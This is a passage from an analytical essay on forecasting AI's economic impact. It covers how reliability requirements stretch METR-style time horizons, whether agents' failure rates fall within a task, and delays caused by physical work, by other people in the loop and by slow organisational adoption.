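The model predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. METR's 2025 paper reported a ratio of about 5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in that study, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 4. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the old set of tasks, the ratio was about 11.

A ratio above 3.1 means that success falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. On shorter tasks, where AI succeeds between 50% and 80% of the time, it does worse than the model predicts from the 50% horizon. With a ratio of 11, tasks at the 80% horizon are one eleventh as long as those at the 50% horizon. If the failure rate were constant, the agent would succeed on 94% of these tasks and fail on 6%. It fails on 20%, more than three times as many.

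The two-year figure is therefore probably too short for anyone who needs high reliability. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon if the ratio is 5, and about 1/2,800 if it is 11. At four months per doubling, the delays would be 31 and 46 months.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. In an earlier reanalysis of METR's data that let the failure rate change during a task, the rate fell for every model. The curve used in that reanalysis fits the data about as well as METR's curve, but its 99% horizon is 20 times shorter, which adds another 17 months to the delay. Ord calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain". They would also be hard to measure directly, because no model could reach 99% if even 2% of the tasks were impossible.

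#### Do agents become safer as they go?

The falling failure rate may mean that an agent which gets through the first part of a task will probably finish it, or it may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of ten hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the difficult half. Its overall 50% horizon would be 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of almost 5. The difficult half would account for most failures on short tasks, and the easy half for nearly all successes on long ones.

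Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if the ratio on METR's curve is at least 4, a mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce the curve exactly. In that case, running agents once per task cannot show whether they become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, however many tasks are used.

An agent's repeated runs at the same task agree with each other more than a constant failure rate allows. If the rate were constant, four successes in a row on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a four-hour task, even if tasks differed in difficulty. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row would then be a quarter of the usual one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* similarly reports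 that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if every run were independent.

Zhao finds no clear sign that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that they rise for leading models. The evidence for a rise is fragile, because a constant rate was compatible with the results for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The runs may also agree because human time is a poor guide to how difficult some tasks are for AI, a reason unrelated to mistakes building up.

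For an employer, whether repeated runs of a task agree matters more than why they agree. If a job involves the same few kinds of task every week and the AI always succeeds at them, it may be reliable enough for that job long before its average success rate reaches 99%. It will take longer to become reliable enough for a job that brings unfamiliar tasks every day.

#### Where reliability explains the delay

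The required success rate depends on how much harm a failure does and who notices it. A mathematician can use a system that solves 3% of open problems, because Lean rejects the failed proofs. This tolerance for failure explains the zero delay in mathematics better than the ease of checking during training does. Medicine is at the other extreme, because nobody is alerted when a screening program misses a case of eye disease.

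Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that reaching high reliability in office work could take far longer than the half-life model implies. Leading models failed about 30% of 1.5-hour tasks in late 2025. Cutting that to 1% would take 4.9 halvings, or 11 to 14 years at their estimated pace. This estimate extrapolates well beyond their data, which cover little more than a year of progress. It also assumes that people would agree 99% of the time about which answers are acceptable, which is doubtful for most office work.

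### Physical action

The direct evidence on physical work is poor. METR's 20-month doubling time for driving comes from records of how far Tesla owners travelled before they had to take over from the software. METR converted those distances to times and assumed a constant failure rate, as in Ord's model. Owners may use the software mainly on roads where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, the driverless taxi service, is probably well ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. The slow progress could therefore be specific to Tesla's software.

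Driving also demands very high reliability, so better data still would not isolate the effect of physical action. Computer use comes closer to isolating it, because a wrong click rarely hurts anyone. Of 550 failed attempts on one computer-use benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, although the AI had often planned its steps correctly. But horizons were about as short on another benchmark, which gave the AI the underlying code of each web page, so inaccurate clicking was not the only problem.

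Laboratory work shows a similar difference between knowing and doing. AI beat virologists on written questions, but in a trial it gave novices no measurable help in completing laboratory tasks. The novices did the tasks by hand, so the trial did not test whether robots could do them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* suggests that the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for robots. Folding a towel takes a person a few seconds, but a robot won't necessarily learn it before a ten-minute job that needs less dexterity. Until there is a better measure, forecasters can't say whether the delay for physical work is fixed or growing.

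### Other people in the loop

Clients, patients and colleagues know things the AI needs, but they may not realise which of those things matter, and they change their minds. The Oxford medical trial isolates this cause of delay better than any other study. In the trial, members of the public did far worse with the models than the models did alone.

But people do not always make AI less useful. The Nairobi clinicians made fewer errors with a tool based on one of the same models. Clinicians already know which symptoms to record, and the tool worked without anyone having to ask it the right question.

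Some work also has to wait for other people, and better AI cannot shorten that wait. If a design project needs five rounds of comments from a client who takes two days over each, it will last at least ten days even if the AI produces every draft in a minute. Such waits limit how fast AI can finish the work, but not necessarily what it can do. They matter most for a target defined by speed, such as the superhuman coder.

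METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. Mertens and colleagues included written management tasks, but writing a staff plan is easier to test than persuading staff to follow it. Forecasters therefore have the least evidence for estimating the delay in work that depends most on other people.

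### How fast organisations adopt AI

Organisations also take time to start using a system that can already do the work, which the causes above do not explain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this delay depends largely on organisations and safety rules. A firm has to change who does what, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Where mistakes can injure people, it also has to show that the system is safe. Most of this work remains even when models improve, so faster progress in AI need not bring equally fast changes in the economy.

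People who expect faster adoption point to coding tools. Anthropic says these tools went from writing very little of its merged code to writing most of it in about 15 months. Mathematicians have also adopted AI quickly.

These examples show that adoption can be fast, but programmers and mathematicians are unusually free to adopt new tools. One person can start using a coding assistant without a licence or a change in the law, and can usually undo its mistakes. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it makes the tool and has staff who know it well, while a hospital doesn't have any of these advantages.

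Even in software, using a tool is only part of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits Chen and Stratton's finding that AI agents increased firms' code output but did not clearly increase releases. The fast growth of coding tools is good evidence against the claim that people are slow to try AI, but weaker evidence against the claim that organisations are slow to benefit from it.

Mertens and colleagues expect AI to improve gradually across many written tasks, which they say leaves governments some time to prepare for the effects on jobs. If recent progress continues, which they treat as a fast scenario, they project that by 2030 leading models will complete most of the tasks they studied to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. This projection covers only what AI will be able to do, and employers could take years longer to rely on it. In safety-critical work the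 lag could persist even as AI improves, because by the time a hospital has spent a year testing a model, the supplier may have replaced it.
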